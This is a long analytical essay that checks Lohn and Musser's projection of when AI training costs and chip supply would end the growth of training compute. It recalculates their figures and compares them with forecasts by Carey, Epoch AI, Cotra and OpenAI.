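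The June 2026 date depends far more on the growth rate than on the price. At constant prices, the cost passes GDP in 2031 if compute doubles every 5.7 months, and in 2040 if it doubles every 10.7 months. Lohn and Musser chose a low price to avoid exaggerating the problem, which shifted the date by a few months. They took the growth rate from OpenAI without a similar allowance for error, and that choice could shift the date by more than a decade.

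The starting point also matters more when growth is slow. With a doubling time of 10.7 months, the projected training cost reaches GDP in 2036 if the projection starts with the brief's $457 million model at the end of 2021, more than four years earlier than if it starts with GPT-3.

Falling prices have a similar effect. Lohn and Musser call their analysis "robust to even very significant changes" in price-performance, which is true if compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months. On that trendline, a doubling of compute per dollar every two years delays the GDP date by 13 months. If compute doubles every 10.7 months instead, the delay is almost 18 years, because cheaper chips offset nearly half of the growth in cost. A projection based on the slower rates would need much better evidence on chip prices than the brief contains.

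Estimating the growth of training costs directly in dollars avoids separate assumptions about compute and prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gives a growth rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for systems released between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.56. At that rate, costs double about every 7.4 months. The formula gives almost the same result, 7.3 months, if compute doubles every 5.7 months and price-performance every 2.2 years. Epoch AI also based its cost estimates on a trend in GPU price-performance, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. If costs start again from GPT-3's $4.6 million and double every 7.4 months, they would pass US GDP in 2034.

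Epoch AI set its threshold at about 1 per cent of GDP, or $233 billion, rather than the whole of it. Costs must double another 6.6 times to rise from 1 per cent of GDP to all of it. On the trendline this takes less than two years, so choosing between the two limits changes the brief's dates only modestly. If compute doubles every 10.7 months at constant prices, the same rise takes about six years.

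## Choosing the spending limit: national projects, GDP and private budgets

Estimating when training will become too expensive requires choosing a spending limit for a single training run. Lohn and Musser compare the trendline with the costs of the National Ignition Facility, finding the Higgs boson and one year of the Apollo programme, and with total US GDP. On the trendline, costs rise from the smallest of these sums to the largest in less than four years. If compute doubles every 10.7 months, the same rise takes about eleven and a half years at constant prices.

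### What the benchmarks can show

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, including food, housing and medical care. No critic would dispute it as a limit, although a training run could exceed it by lasting several years and drawing on each year's output, or by using contributions from other countries. This would extend the trendline only slightly. The world economy is roughly four times the size of the American one, which allows two more doublings, or about seven months.

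The costs of the fusion laboratory and the Higgs search show what governments have already paid for basic research. Those totals cover equipment that took years to build and served many experiments, whereas the cost of a training run covers a single computation. Past spending also shows only the least that somebody was willing to pay, not the most that anyone would. Lohn and Musser first use the figures as this kind of minimum, to argue that $450 million for a model would be large but obtainable.

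"AI and Compute" considers even the cost of the Higgs search, $13.25 billion, an improbable sum to spend on one model in the near term. The trendline reaches that sum in May 2023, yet the paper allows two to three years from the end of 2021 before the trend must break. The predicted run costs about $60 billion after two years and about $700 billion, nearly 3 per cent of GDP, after three. The paper's deadline therefore leaves room for a developer willing to pay roughly five to fifty times the amount it considers improbable.

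How much anyone will pay depends on the return they expect. A physics laboratory earns little, so its budget depends on what taxpayers will accept. A company's limit could be much higher or much lower, depending on whether it expects the model to earn more than it cost. CSET's later summary lists weak returns among the pressures against scaling, because larger models are expensive to run as well as to train, and for many abilities each increase in size may bring less improvement. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, reports a similar argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that if recent progress took such enormous increases in compute, people should reconsider how much further progress more compute will bring. Lohn and Musser compare training costs only with past spending and don't estimate revenue, so their lower benchmarks are judgements about willingness to pay that leave out expected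 returns, the main thing that determines it.

### Apollo's share of GDP was 0.4 per cent

Lohn and Musser write that the Apollo programme cost 2.2 per cent of GDP a year, which would be about $450 billion today. They cite a Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). In that report, 2.2 per cent is Apollo's share of federal spending in 1966, its most expensive year. Its share of GDP that year was 0.4 per cent. The two shares are in consecutive sentences of the report's summary, so they are easy to confuse.

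The brief's $450 billion implies an economy of about $20.5 trillion. At 0.4 per cent, Apollo's peak year would cost about $82 billion today, less than a fifth of the brief's figure. The correction to the date is

log₂(450 ÷ 82) × 3.4 months ≈ 2.46 × 3.4 months ≈ 8.4 months

The trendline therefore passes the cost of Apollo in February 2024, not October 2024. The GDP date stays the same because it doesn't depend on Apollo. The mistake worked against the brief's argument, since the projected cost passes Apollo's sooner than Lohn and Musser thought. If compute doubled every 10.7 months, the same error would shift the date by more than two years.

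Carey gives a slightly higher share, about 0.5 per cent of GDP, because he counted all of NASA's spending. NASA spent $4.5 billion in 1966, when GDP was $815 billion. According to Stine, $3.0 billion of that spending went to Apollo. This is 0.37 per cent of Carey's GDP figure, which rounds to Stine's own figure of 0.4 per cent.

Even the corrected sum is based on a peak year and scaled up with the economy. Adjusted only for inflation, the entire programme cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, an average of $7 billion a year. The trendline passes that average in early 2023. "One year of Apollo" can mean anything from $7 billion to $82 billion, depending on whether it refers to the programme's cost or its burden on the economy.

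Stine compares these crash programmes with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, while energy research never rose above 0.1 per cent. She points out that the two larger programmes responded to a military threat or a rival's lead, had one clear goal and produced technology for the government's own use. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell on the open market. By her criteria, building a bigger AI model is more like energy research, unless a government comes to see it as a matter of national security. In today's economy, 0.1 per cent of GDP is about $20 billion, which the trendline reaches in July 2023.

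Her account of the Manhattan Project also gives reason not to treat such limits as fixed. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. Congressional leaders gave the War Department more or less whatever it asked for without knowing what the money was for, and nobody had decided in advance how much an atomic bomb was worth.

### Carey's limits for governments and companies

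In July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey made the same kind of argument as the brief. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which he thought had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had put the hardware's cost at up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. At Google's public price for TPUs, the final run alone would also have cost $35 million. Carey assumed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of this, and estimated $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

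Carey set the limit for the US government, which he considered the richest possible buyer, at 1 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion. He took that share from the Manhattan Project. It is higher than Stine's 0.4 per cent because it divides three years of spending by a single year's GDP. Using her figure would end the trend five to seven months earlier. Carey also cited much heavier spending on nuclear weapons after the war, about 4.5 per cent of GDP for several years. A government that feared falling behind a rival might spend that much, which would extend the trend by nine to eleven months.

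For companies, Carey set the limit at $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would reach the limit for companies after 3.7 to 4.6 years and the limit for the government after 4.9 to 6.0 years. If specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than ordinary progress would, the trend could last three to four years longer. Together, these cases give his range of 3.5 to 10 years, from early 2022 to mid-2028.

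Carey made a small error in converting the doubling time to annual growth. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. He subtracted the fall in prices from 0.97 instead of 1.03. With this corrected, the cost reaches $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The change is less than six months, which is well within the uncertainty of his other assumptions.

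Carey called his figures upper bounds, because the trend could stop at any time if AI research turned out to be less useful than investors hoped. For the trend to last much more than a decade, he thought, economic output would have to grow at least tenfold every year, which only an extremely powerful AI technology could bring about. Such a technology would also justify the spending. In Carey's account, then, the returns from AI could either raise or lower the spending limit, a possibility that the brief leaves out.

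The brief and Carey's post give similar dates for when one training run would cost $200 billion. The brief's trendline reaches that cost in June 2024 at constant prices, and Carey's estimate is between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Their figures for earlier years differ much more. For the end of 2021, Carey's assumptions give a cost of $3 billion to $13 billion, compared with $457 million in the brief. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which was far above the brief's trendline, and then assumed that falling prices would slow the rise in cost.

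A research budget of $20 billion is only a rough guide to how much a company could spend on one training run. No company would spend its whole research budget on one run, but it could go beyond that budget by borrowing, raising money from investors or treating training as an investment in a product. Epoch AI compares a ceiling of $200 billion with the 2021 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $258 billion. It finds such spending implausible then but very plausible ten or more years later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, also based its limit on large technology companies. It estimated that they could pay for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4 without government help. The cost would grow by much less than a million times, because effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra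 operations.

### Later estimates with slower growth

In 2022, some of the team that produced Sevilla and colleagues' dataset repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months. In their pessimistic case, the price of compute falls tenfold every 12 years and the fast growth lasts about 8 more years. In the middle case, the price falls tenfold every 7 years, specialised chips add about 3 years of growth, and the growth lasts about 12 years. In the optimistic case, the price falls tenfold every 4 years, specialised chips add about 6 years, and the growth lasts about 18.

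Carey's starting cost of $10 million and limit of $200 billion reproduce these results. At the three rates of price decline, the cost takes 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years to reach the limit, before any extra years for specialised chips. Starting from the same $10 million four years later is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, in which no model cost more to train than AlphaGo Zero until Megatron-Turing NLG, about four years after it.

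The team weighted the three cases at 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, which were their own best guesses. The weighted average is a little over nine years, or 2031. In their model, growth slows gradually towards a doubling every 20 months, the pace before deep learning, rather than stopping at the limit. This fits the brief's expectation of a slowdown better than a date on which the money runs out.

A reader asked why they had used six months when the same dataset showed a doubling time of about ten months for the largest projects. The choice matters because with ten months the pessimistic case lasts more than 15 years. When another reader asked about costs, one of the team recommended the brief as a source of "rather upper bounds". That description is fair, but an upper bound on cost gives an early date for when real training budgets would hit a ceiling.

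Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had assumed that spending growth would slow well before spending reached its limit. Her 2020 report forecasts when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, might become affordable. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, she combined estimates of hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She expected even rich laboratories to find it noticeably harder to raise more than that, so she assumed that spending would then double only every two years, up to 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP.

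Cotra put spending at $100 billion by 2040, but doubling every two years gives about $180 billion by the start of that year and more than $233 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP in 2021, before the end of it. Forecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, expected far less, with median forecasts of $35 million for the most expensive run by 2024 and a doubling of spending every 8.4 years. At that rate, spending would take more than a century to reach $233 billion. The gap of a century comes almost entirely from different opinions about how much developers would be willing to spend.

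In January 2023, Epoch AI published its own forecast of when a training run would cost $233 billion. Its simplest version starts with Minerva, a Google model for solving mathematical problems that cost an estimated $3.27 million to train in 2022. It assumes that costs keep growing at the historical rate for all systems, which gives 2032. Using the slower rate for large-scale systems gives 2047.

Epoch AI's preferred forecast relies more on judgement. The author combined the two growth rates into one of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, at which the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2035. The author thought this possible but less likely than not, and chose a lower rate, partly because Cotra expected spending growth to slow and partly because Lohn and Musser had argued that spending could not plausibly approach GDP. The author first cut the rate to 0.3, which moves the date to 2036, and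 then, deferring more strongly to Cotra, to 0.2. Starting from $380 million in 2025, spending at this last rate would reach $200 billion in 2040, with a 90 per cent interval from 2033 to 2062.

This reasoning is partly circular. The author lowered the growth rate because costs seemed to reach the limit too soon, and then used the lower rate to predict when they would reach it. The agreement with Cotra's assumptions on 2040 is weak evidence because one forecast was partly based on the other. The brief's argument also gives little reason for lowering the rate. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, Minerva's cost would not reach US GDP until about 2040, so the fact that a country can't spend all of its GDP on training does not rule out that rate in the 2020s or most of the 2030s.

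Epoch AI also objected to the brief's starting cost, and was 70 per cent confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million, a tenth of the brief's figure. Lohn and Musser replied by email that they had meant to show that the growth was unsustainable, not to estimate the highest cost in 2021. This is a sound defence of their main claim, which depends little on the starting cost.

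The table compares the main projections by how quickly the cost of the largest training run doubles, after allowing for any fall in the price of compute.

| Projection | Starting cost | Cost doubles every | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $10 million in 2018 | 4 to 5 months | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, US government | $10 million in 2018 | 4 to 5 months | $200 billion | 2023 to 2024, or up to 2028 with much cheaper specialised chips |
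| Cotra's 2020 assumptions | $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | $233 billion | 2040 |
| Lohn and Musser, Apollo corrected | $457 million at the end of 2021 | 3.4 months | $82 billion | February 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser, US GDP | $457 million at the end of 2021 | 3.4 months | $26.3 trillion | June 2026 |
| 2022 replication of Carey's calculation | $10 million in 2022 | 7 to 10 months | $200 billion | 2030, 2034 or 2040 |
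| Epoch AI, historical growth | $3.27 million in 2022 | 7.4 months | $233 billion | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, preferred forecast | $380 million in 2025 | 18 months | $233 billion | 2040 |

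## Chip supply and training across many processors: the two limits besides cost

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that a developer who can pay for a training run can also get the chips. Lohn and Musser drop this assumption after discussing prices. They wrote during a global chip shortage, when GPUs sold for two or three times their retail price, and thought compute might become more expensive instead of cheaper. They therefore estimated how many accelerators existed and when a single model on the trendline would need all of them.

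### Counting the accelerators

Lohn and Musser had to piece the number together from market reports. Chipmakers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia accounted for 15.23 per cent of them, or about 75 million a year. Nvidia earned 37 per cent of its revenue from data centres, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37 per cent of its GPUs went there too. Nvidia reportedly had 80 per cent of the market for data-centre accelerators, and dividing by 0.8 adds the other makers:

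123 million × 4 × 0.1523 × 0.37 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 35 million accelerators a year

If accelerators last three years, about 105 million are in service at any time. Lohn and Musser assumed that each one runs at 163 teraFLOPS, a speed that Nvidia researchers had measured on A100 GPUs. Working on one model for three years, they would perform

105 million × 0.163 petaFLOPS × 1,095 days ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰ petaFLOPS-days

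The trendline reaches this total about 14 doublings, or 48 months, after the end of 2021, which gives the brief's date of December 2025. Training that model would cost more than $8 trillion at the brief's cloud price. The trendline therefore reaches the limit of chip supply about six months before the cost of a training run passes US GDP.

### The count was at least ten times too high

The 37 per cent is the weakest step. A product's share of revenue equals its share of units only if everything the company sells costs about the same, and data-centre GPUs cost far more than gaming cards. If they cost k times as much on average, their share of units is

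0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.63k)

With k = 1, this gives the brief's 37 per cent. With k = 20, it gives less than 3 per cent, or about 2 million Nvidia GPUs a year instead of 28 million. Lohn and Musser acknowledge the problem in a footnote and say their figure is probably too high.

Nvidia's revenue shows how large the error is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chips puts the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. At the lower price, 28 million A100s would have brought in $280 billion, but Nvidia's data-centre division had revenue of $15 billion in the year from February 2022.

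The starting figure of 123 million is doubtful too. It appears to come from Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm whose quarterly totals cover graphics processors for PCs, as TechPowerUp's *JPR* shows for a later quarter. If so, it may exclude data-centre chips.

Later counts are much lower. The 2022 figure from the analyst firm TechInsights is calculated from its 2023 count and the 42 per cent growth reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024). The other later figures are sums of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* and *AI chip production*.

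| Source | Period | Chips counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser | One year, at 2021 rates | All data-centre accelerators | 35 million, including 28 million from Nvidia |
| TechInsights | 2022 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 2022, without January | Nvidia's leading AI chips | 0.77 million |
| TechInsights | 2023 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 3.76 million |
| Epoch AI | 2023 | Nvidia's leading AI chips | 1.3 million |
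| Epoch AI | January to September 2025 | Leading AI chips from five makers | About 7 million |

The last figure accounts for a correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* that lowered the estimated number of Amazon Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Even in 2025, after three years of very fast growth, the five makers were shipping only 9 to 10 million leading AI chips a year.

The TechInsights count is the fairer comparison because it includes weaker chips that mostly run finished models, which Lohn and Musser also meant to count. Their count of Nvidia GPUs is more than ten times the TechInsights figure for 2022. Epoch AI's narrower count is closer to the number of chips suitable for training a very large model, and Lohn and Musser's figure is 36 times higher.

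As with prices, a tenfold error in the estimated number of chips moves the date by only about 11 months. Lohn and Musser write that the limit would still arrive by December 2026 with an error of this size, but that date assumes there are ten times more chips than they estimated. With ten times fewer, the limit would arrive in January 2025, and with 36 times fewer, in July 2024. They also cite a claim by Nvidia that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of the compute used in AI applications. If only the rest were available for training, the limit would arrive another 8 to 11 months earlier.

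### Supply that grows

The calculation also assumes that the number of chips and their speed do not increase, but both have risen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips sold by about the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia GPUs that succeeded the A100.

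An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole stock could perform about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second. The brief's assumed stock of 105 million slower chips could perform 1.7 × 10²². Lohn and Musser had assumed far too many chips, each much too slow for 2025, and the two errors had almost cancelled out by their deadline. Even at full advertised speed, the real stock would have needed about 3.4 years to train the model that the trendline predicted for December 2025, so the brief correctly concluded that chip supply would break the trend by then.

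Supply is a much looser limit at the rate training compute has actually grown, about fivefold a year. The largest training runs are still growing faster than the supply of chips, particularly now that supply growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But a developer can grow faster than the chip supply for some time by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and that much of the total was still outside the leading laboratories.

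Shortages did continue after the brief, though not always of processors. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI chip production in 2025 depended mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor in one unit.

### Splitting a model across chips

A developer who has enough chips must still get them to work on the same model. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which every processor holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own slice of the data. After each step, the processors combine the adjustments each has calculated, so all the copies stay identical.

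This stops working when the model no longer fits in one chip's memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes, and training needs extra memory for intermediate results. Developers therefore split the model itself. They can put different layers on different processors, which pass data from one to the next. They can also divide the calculations within a layer, but the processors must then exchange results at every layer, so they need very fast connections.

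The brief's example is Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters. Its developers spread the layers over 35 servers and divided each layer among the eight GPUs in a server, so one copy of the model took up 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser report that eight copies ran at once on a total of 4,480 GPUs, but eight copies would use only 2,240. Either there were sixteen copies or the configuration they describe used half of the machine.

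All three methods make processors wait for one another, and the delays tend to grow with the number of chips. Lohn and Musser call managing communication between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. They add that some experts doubted whether developers could spread transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, over many more processors than they already had. The brief doesn't measure how quickly the delays grow, so it gives no date for this limit. The one relevant figure it uses, 163 teraFLOPS, is about half of the A100's advertised speed with 16-bit numbers, so communication was not yet wasting most of the chips' time at the scale of 2021.

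### Clusters of 100,000 chips

Developers soon used far more than 4,480 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster of 25,000 A100s, and Meta used around 20,000 GPUs for Llama 3. xAI took 122 days to build Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, for its Grok 3 model. Colossus opened in August 2024, less than three years after Megatron-Turing NLG was announced, with over twenty times as many GPUs. Cottier (2026) found in *Largest AI Data Center* that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then.

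Faster chips are part of the explanation. In Epoch AI's conversion, one H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, and one B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is equivalent to about eight. A developer can therefore do more computation without coordinating more processors.

Connections between chips have also improved. Most of Nvidia's newer GPUs come in racks of 72 that share a fast internal network, whereas Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on servers that each linked eight GPUs this closely. More of the heaviest traffic can now stay inside a rack.

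The traffic jams described in the brief were real, and engineers also had to redesign software to get past them. Meta engineers write in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) that traditional communication methods are too slow at this scale. They developed a replacement, NCCLX, for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs and report substantial efficiency gains in tests with the Llama 4 model.

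Another approach is to let chips calculate and communicate at the same time. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta accelerator with separate circuits for exchanging results, so the main processor can keep working. During training, this traffic slows simultaneous calculations by less than 0.5 per cent. That figure covers only interference on the chip, not all the time a large cluster loses to waiting. Both papers come from the company that built the systems, and neither shows how efficiently 100,000 chips can train one model.

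Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of what the connections between processors cost. In the year to January 2023, networking equipment brought in $3.7 billion of the data-centre division's $15 billion, or about a quarter. In the first three quarters of the 2026 financial year, it brought in $20.4 billion of $131.4 billion, or 16 per cent. If communication had become the main obstacle, customers would probably be spending a growing share on it, although they also buy networking equipment from other companies.

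Communication between chips was a serious engineering problem, but probably not the main impediment over the next few years. In 2025, Epoch AI listed chip purchases, data centres, power plants and chip factories as constraints on further growth, but not the coordination of processors. This doesn't mean that developers could have kept up the old trend, which by the end of 2025 would have required about a thousand times as many chips as Colossus had, even for a three-year training run.

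### The brief's estimate for GPT-4

OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so Lohn and Musser defined it as a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3. They estimated, without relying on the trendline, that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. That amount of compute corresponds to 7,600 GPUs running for a year at 163 teraFLOPS each. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs for a year, which is about 11 per cent of the leading AI chips that Nvidia shipped in 2022. Lohn and Musser put it at only 0.2 per cent of the accelerators shipped annually, but their overcount of accelerators makes the task look too easy.

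The estimates use equations from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They had found that a language model's errors fall in a predictable way as its size, its training data and its compute increase. The three quantities are linked by a simple approximation:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the same count as for AlexNet, with two operations per parameter for each token, multiplied by three for training.

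For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and the dataset 1.8 times as large. The brief's figures follow this rule closely. Its 100-trillion-parameter model is 5.7 times the size of its GPT-4 and needs 11 times the compute, which leaves room for only 1.9 times the data.

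In March 2022, two months after the brief, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, both should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, using about as much compute. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the data.

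The table applies the approximation to both rules. The brief gives no data size for its GPT-4, but its other figures imply one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (petaFLOPS-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 |
| The brief's GPT-4 | 17.5 trillion | 370 billion | 450,000 |
| A model of that size at 20 tokens per parameter | 17.5 trillion | 350 trillion | 425 million |
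| Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4, at 20 tokens per parameter | 410 billion | 8 trillion | 230,000 |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or compute. Epoch AI later estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. The estimate is plausible for the reported hardware, since 25,000 A100s running at 163 teraFLOPS each would take 57 days. The brief's figure is about twice as high, which is close for an estimate made before the model existed.

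Lohn and Musser's compute estimate came close partly by luck. They combined a very large model with very little data, and the product of the two was about right. Their model, with 17.5 trillion parameters, would have been trained on barely more text than GPT-3. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, it needed nearly a thousand times as much compute as they calculated. Their cost estimate of $200 million was further off, at five times the $40 million that Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated for the run on owned chips.

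The revised rule also weakens the brief's argument about coordination. Lohn and Musser expected coordinating processors to become harder as the number of parameters grew, and saw serious technical challenges for models above roughly one trillion. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of GPT-4's estimated compute is a model with about 410 billion parameters, smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG. A developer could use most of the additional chips to run more copies of the model on different slices of the data, instead of splitting each copy into more pieces. This also has limits, because beyond a certain point, processing more examples in each step adds little to what the model learns.

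## How OpenAI's researchers read the same curve

Lohn and Musser took their growth rate from OpenAI, whose researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from it. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years and warned against being confident that it would soon end.

### OpenAI's outlook in 2018

In OpenAI's post, Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to "eventually" limit how many chips developers used at once, and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip. They did not claim that compute could grow tenfold a year forever, but they thought developers were still far from these limits. The largest training runs used hardware that had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

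That gap looks enormous, but growth at the trend's own pace closes it in about five years. If the machines for one run cost $5 million and chip prices stay the same, the cost reaches $1 trillion after

log₂($1 trillion ÷ $5 million) × 3.4 months ≈ 17.6 × 3.4 months ≈ 60 months

Starting from $9 million gives 57 months and from $1 million gives 68, so the date falls between early 2023 and early 2024. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would be nine to eleven months later. Amodei and Hernandez did not publish this calculation, but it fits their estimate of "several more years".

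They also thought inference left room for training compute to grow. Companies used most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could switch some of those chips to training or afford to buy many more. Lohn and Musser make the opposite point, that inference leaves fewer chips for training. The disagreement matters little because the trend is so steep. On the Nvidia figures Lohn and Musser cite, moving every inference chip to training would sustain it for less than a year.

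Part of OpenAI's technical case was that startups were designing AI chips and claimed that some would do much more computation per watt within a year or two. Researchers had also found ways to use more chips at once, such as architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design. Between 2014 and 2016, diminishing returns from adding chips had limited the value of larger runs, and these methods raised that limit for at least some applications. Amodei and Hernandez suggested combining them. A search that trains 100 networks at a time, each on 100 chips, can use 10,000 chips.

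The data traffic jams described in the brief arise when a single model is trained across many chips. The architecture search on OpenAI's chart instead trained 12,800 separate networks, which have little need to exchange results. By 2021 the largest models were single language models spread over thousands of chips, and the methods that encouraged OpenAI in 2018 helped less with these.

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They did not predict that it would continue, and they added that past trends could not show how long it would last. They thought even a reasonable chance of rapid increases in AI capabilities made it urgent to address safety and malicious use.

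In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the analysis back to 1959 and found that AI winters, periods when interest in the field collapsed, seemed to have had little effect on compute. OpenAI said it was very uncertain about the future but found it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop. The addendum added no models from after 2017, so it could not show the slowdown that Lyzhov later found.

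OpenAI also recommended that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of that research was becoming more expensive. In a note, OpenAI mentions having already asked Congress for such funding that year, probably in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), which its policy director wrote for a House science committee hearing in June. OpenAI had also proposed dedicated computing clusters on which academia and industry could jointly test AI systems for safety.

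### Brockman's five years

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, made a stronger claim on 26 June 2018, six weeks after the original post. He told two House subcommittees that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using "today's proven hardware technologies", without breakthroughs such as quantum or optical computing (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018, transcript).

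Brockman compared the growth to a phone battery whose life increases from a day to 800 years and then, five years later, to 100 million years. He meant growth at the full rate, since a 300,000-fold increase turns one day into about 820 years, and five more years of doubling every 3.5 months turn that into about 120 million. Scaling AlexNet's compute by the same factor as his 100-million-year battery gives a training run of more than 200 million petaFLOPS-days by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 1/900 of that.

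His forecast considered the technology but not its cost. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply compute by about 145,000. If the price of compute had stayed constant, the cost of the machines for one training run would have risen from single-digit millions of dollars to between $145 billion and $1.3 trillion. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, they would have cost at least $25 billion.

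His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more careful. He also expects the trend to continue there, and mentions more than 45 startups building AI hardware, most of them with proven technology. But his five-year claim is only that current technology "allows for substantial increases in compute each year". This claim held up much better, as compute grew about 2.4-fold a year on average from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, with most of the increase coming after GPT-3.

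Brockman used the forecast in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), told the same hearing that human-level AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Brockman replied that nobody could rule AGI out while compute was growing so fast, but he did not claim it was near. His main advice was to measure progress in AI. The earlier *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) made measurement and forecasting one of its three main topics a month before OpenAI published the trend.

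VentureBeat (2019) reported that Brockman repeated the battery comparison at a 2019 conference and said that compute had grown tenfold each year since 2012. OpenAI's published data supported that rate only up to the end of 2017.

### The two readings side by side

| | OpenAI, 2018 and 2019 | Lohn and Musser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How should people prepare in case the growth continues? | When must the growth slow, and where will progress come from then? |
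| Unit | Operations, with a few dollar figures for scale | Dollars, converted from operations |
| Burden of proof | On anyone confident that the trend will soon end | On anyone who expects the trend to continue |
| Time horizon | Several more years from 2018, or five according to Brockman | Two to three years from the end of 2021 at the latest |
| Advice | Work on safety and misuse, measure progress, fund academic research | Invest in talent and training, widen access to compute and large models |

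How much evidence a forecast of compute growth needs depends largely on how it will be used. A reasonable chance of continued growth is enough to justify preparing for more powerful AI. But a government deciding whether to spend on computers or researchers needs to know what is likely, and a trend that would soon cost more than GDP to sustain is a poor basis for its budget.

The choice of unit also follows from the question. The number of operations is a better guide than dollars to what a model may be able to do, but a chart of operations has no obvious upper limit. Lohn and Musser convert the same curve into dollars, which lets them compare it with how much money companies and governments have.

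The time horizons conflict less than they appear to. Several years from May 2018 means 2021 or later, and Lohn and Musser thought the trend could last until the end of 2023 or 2024 at the latest. Even Brockman's five years, ending in June 2023, fall within that limit. But by then a model on the brief's trendline would cost about $18 billion, more than the search for the Higgs boson cost, and Lohn and Musser thought such spending improbable.

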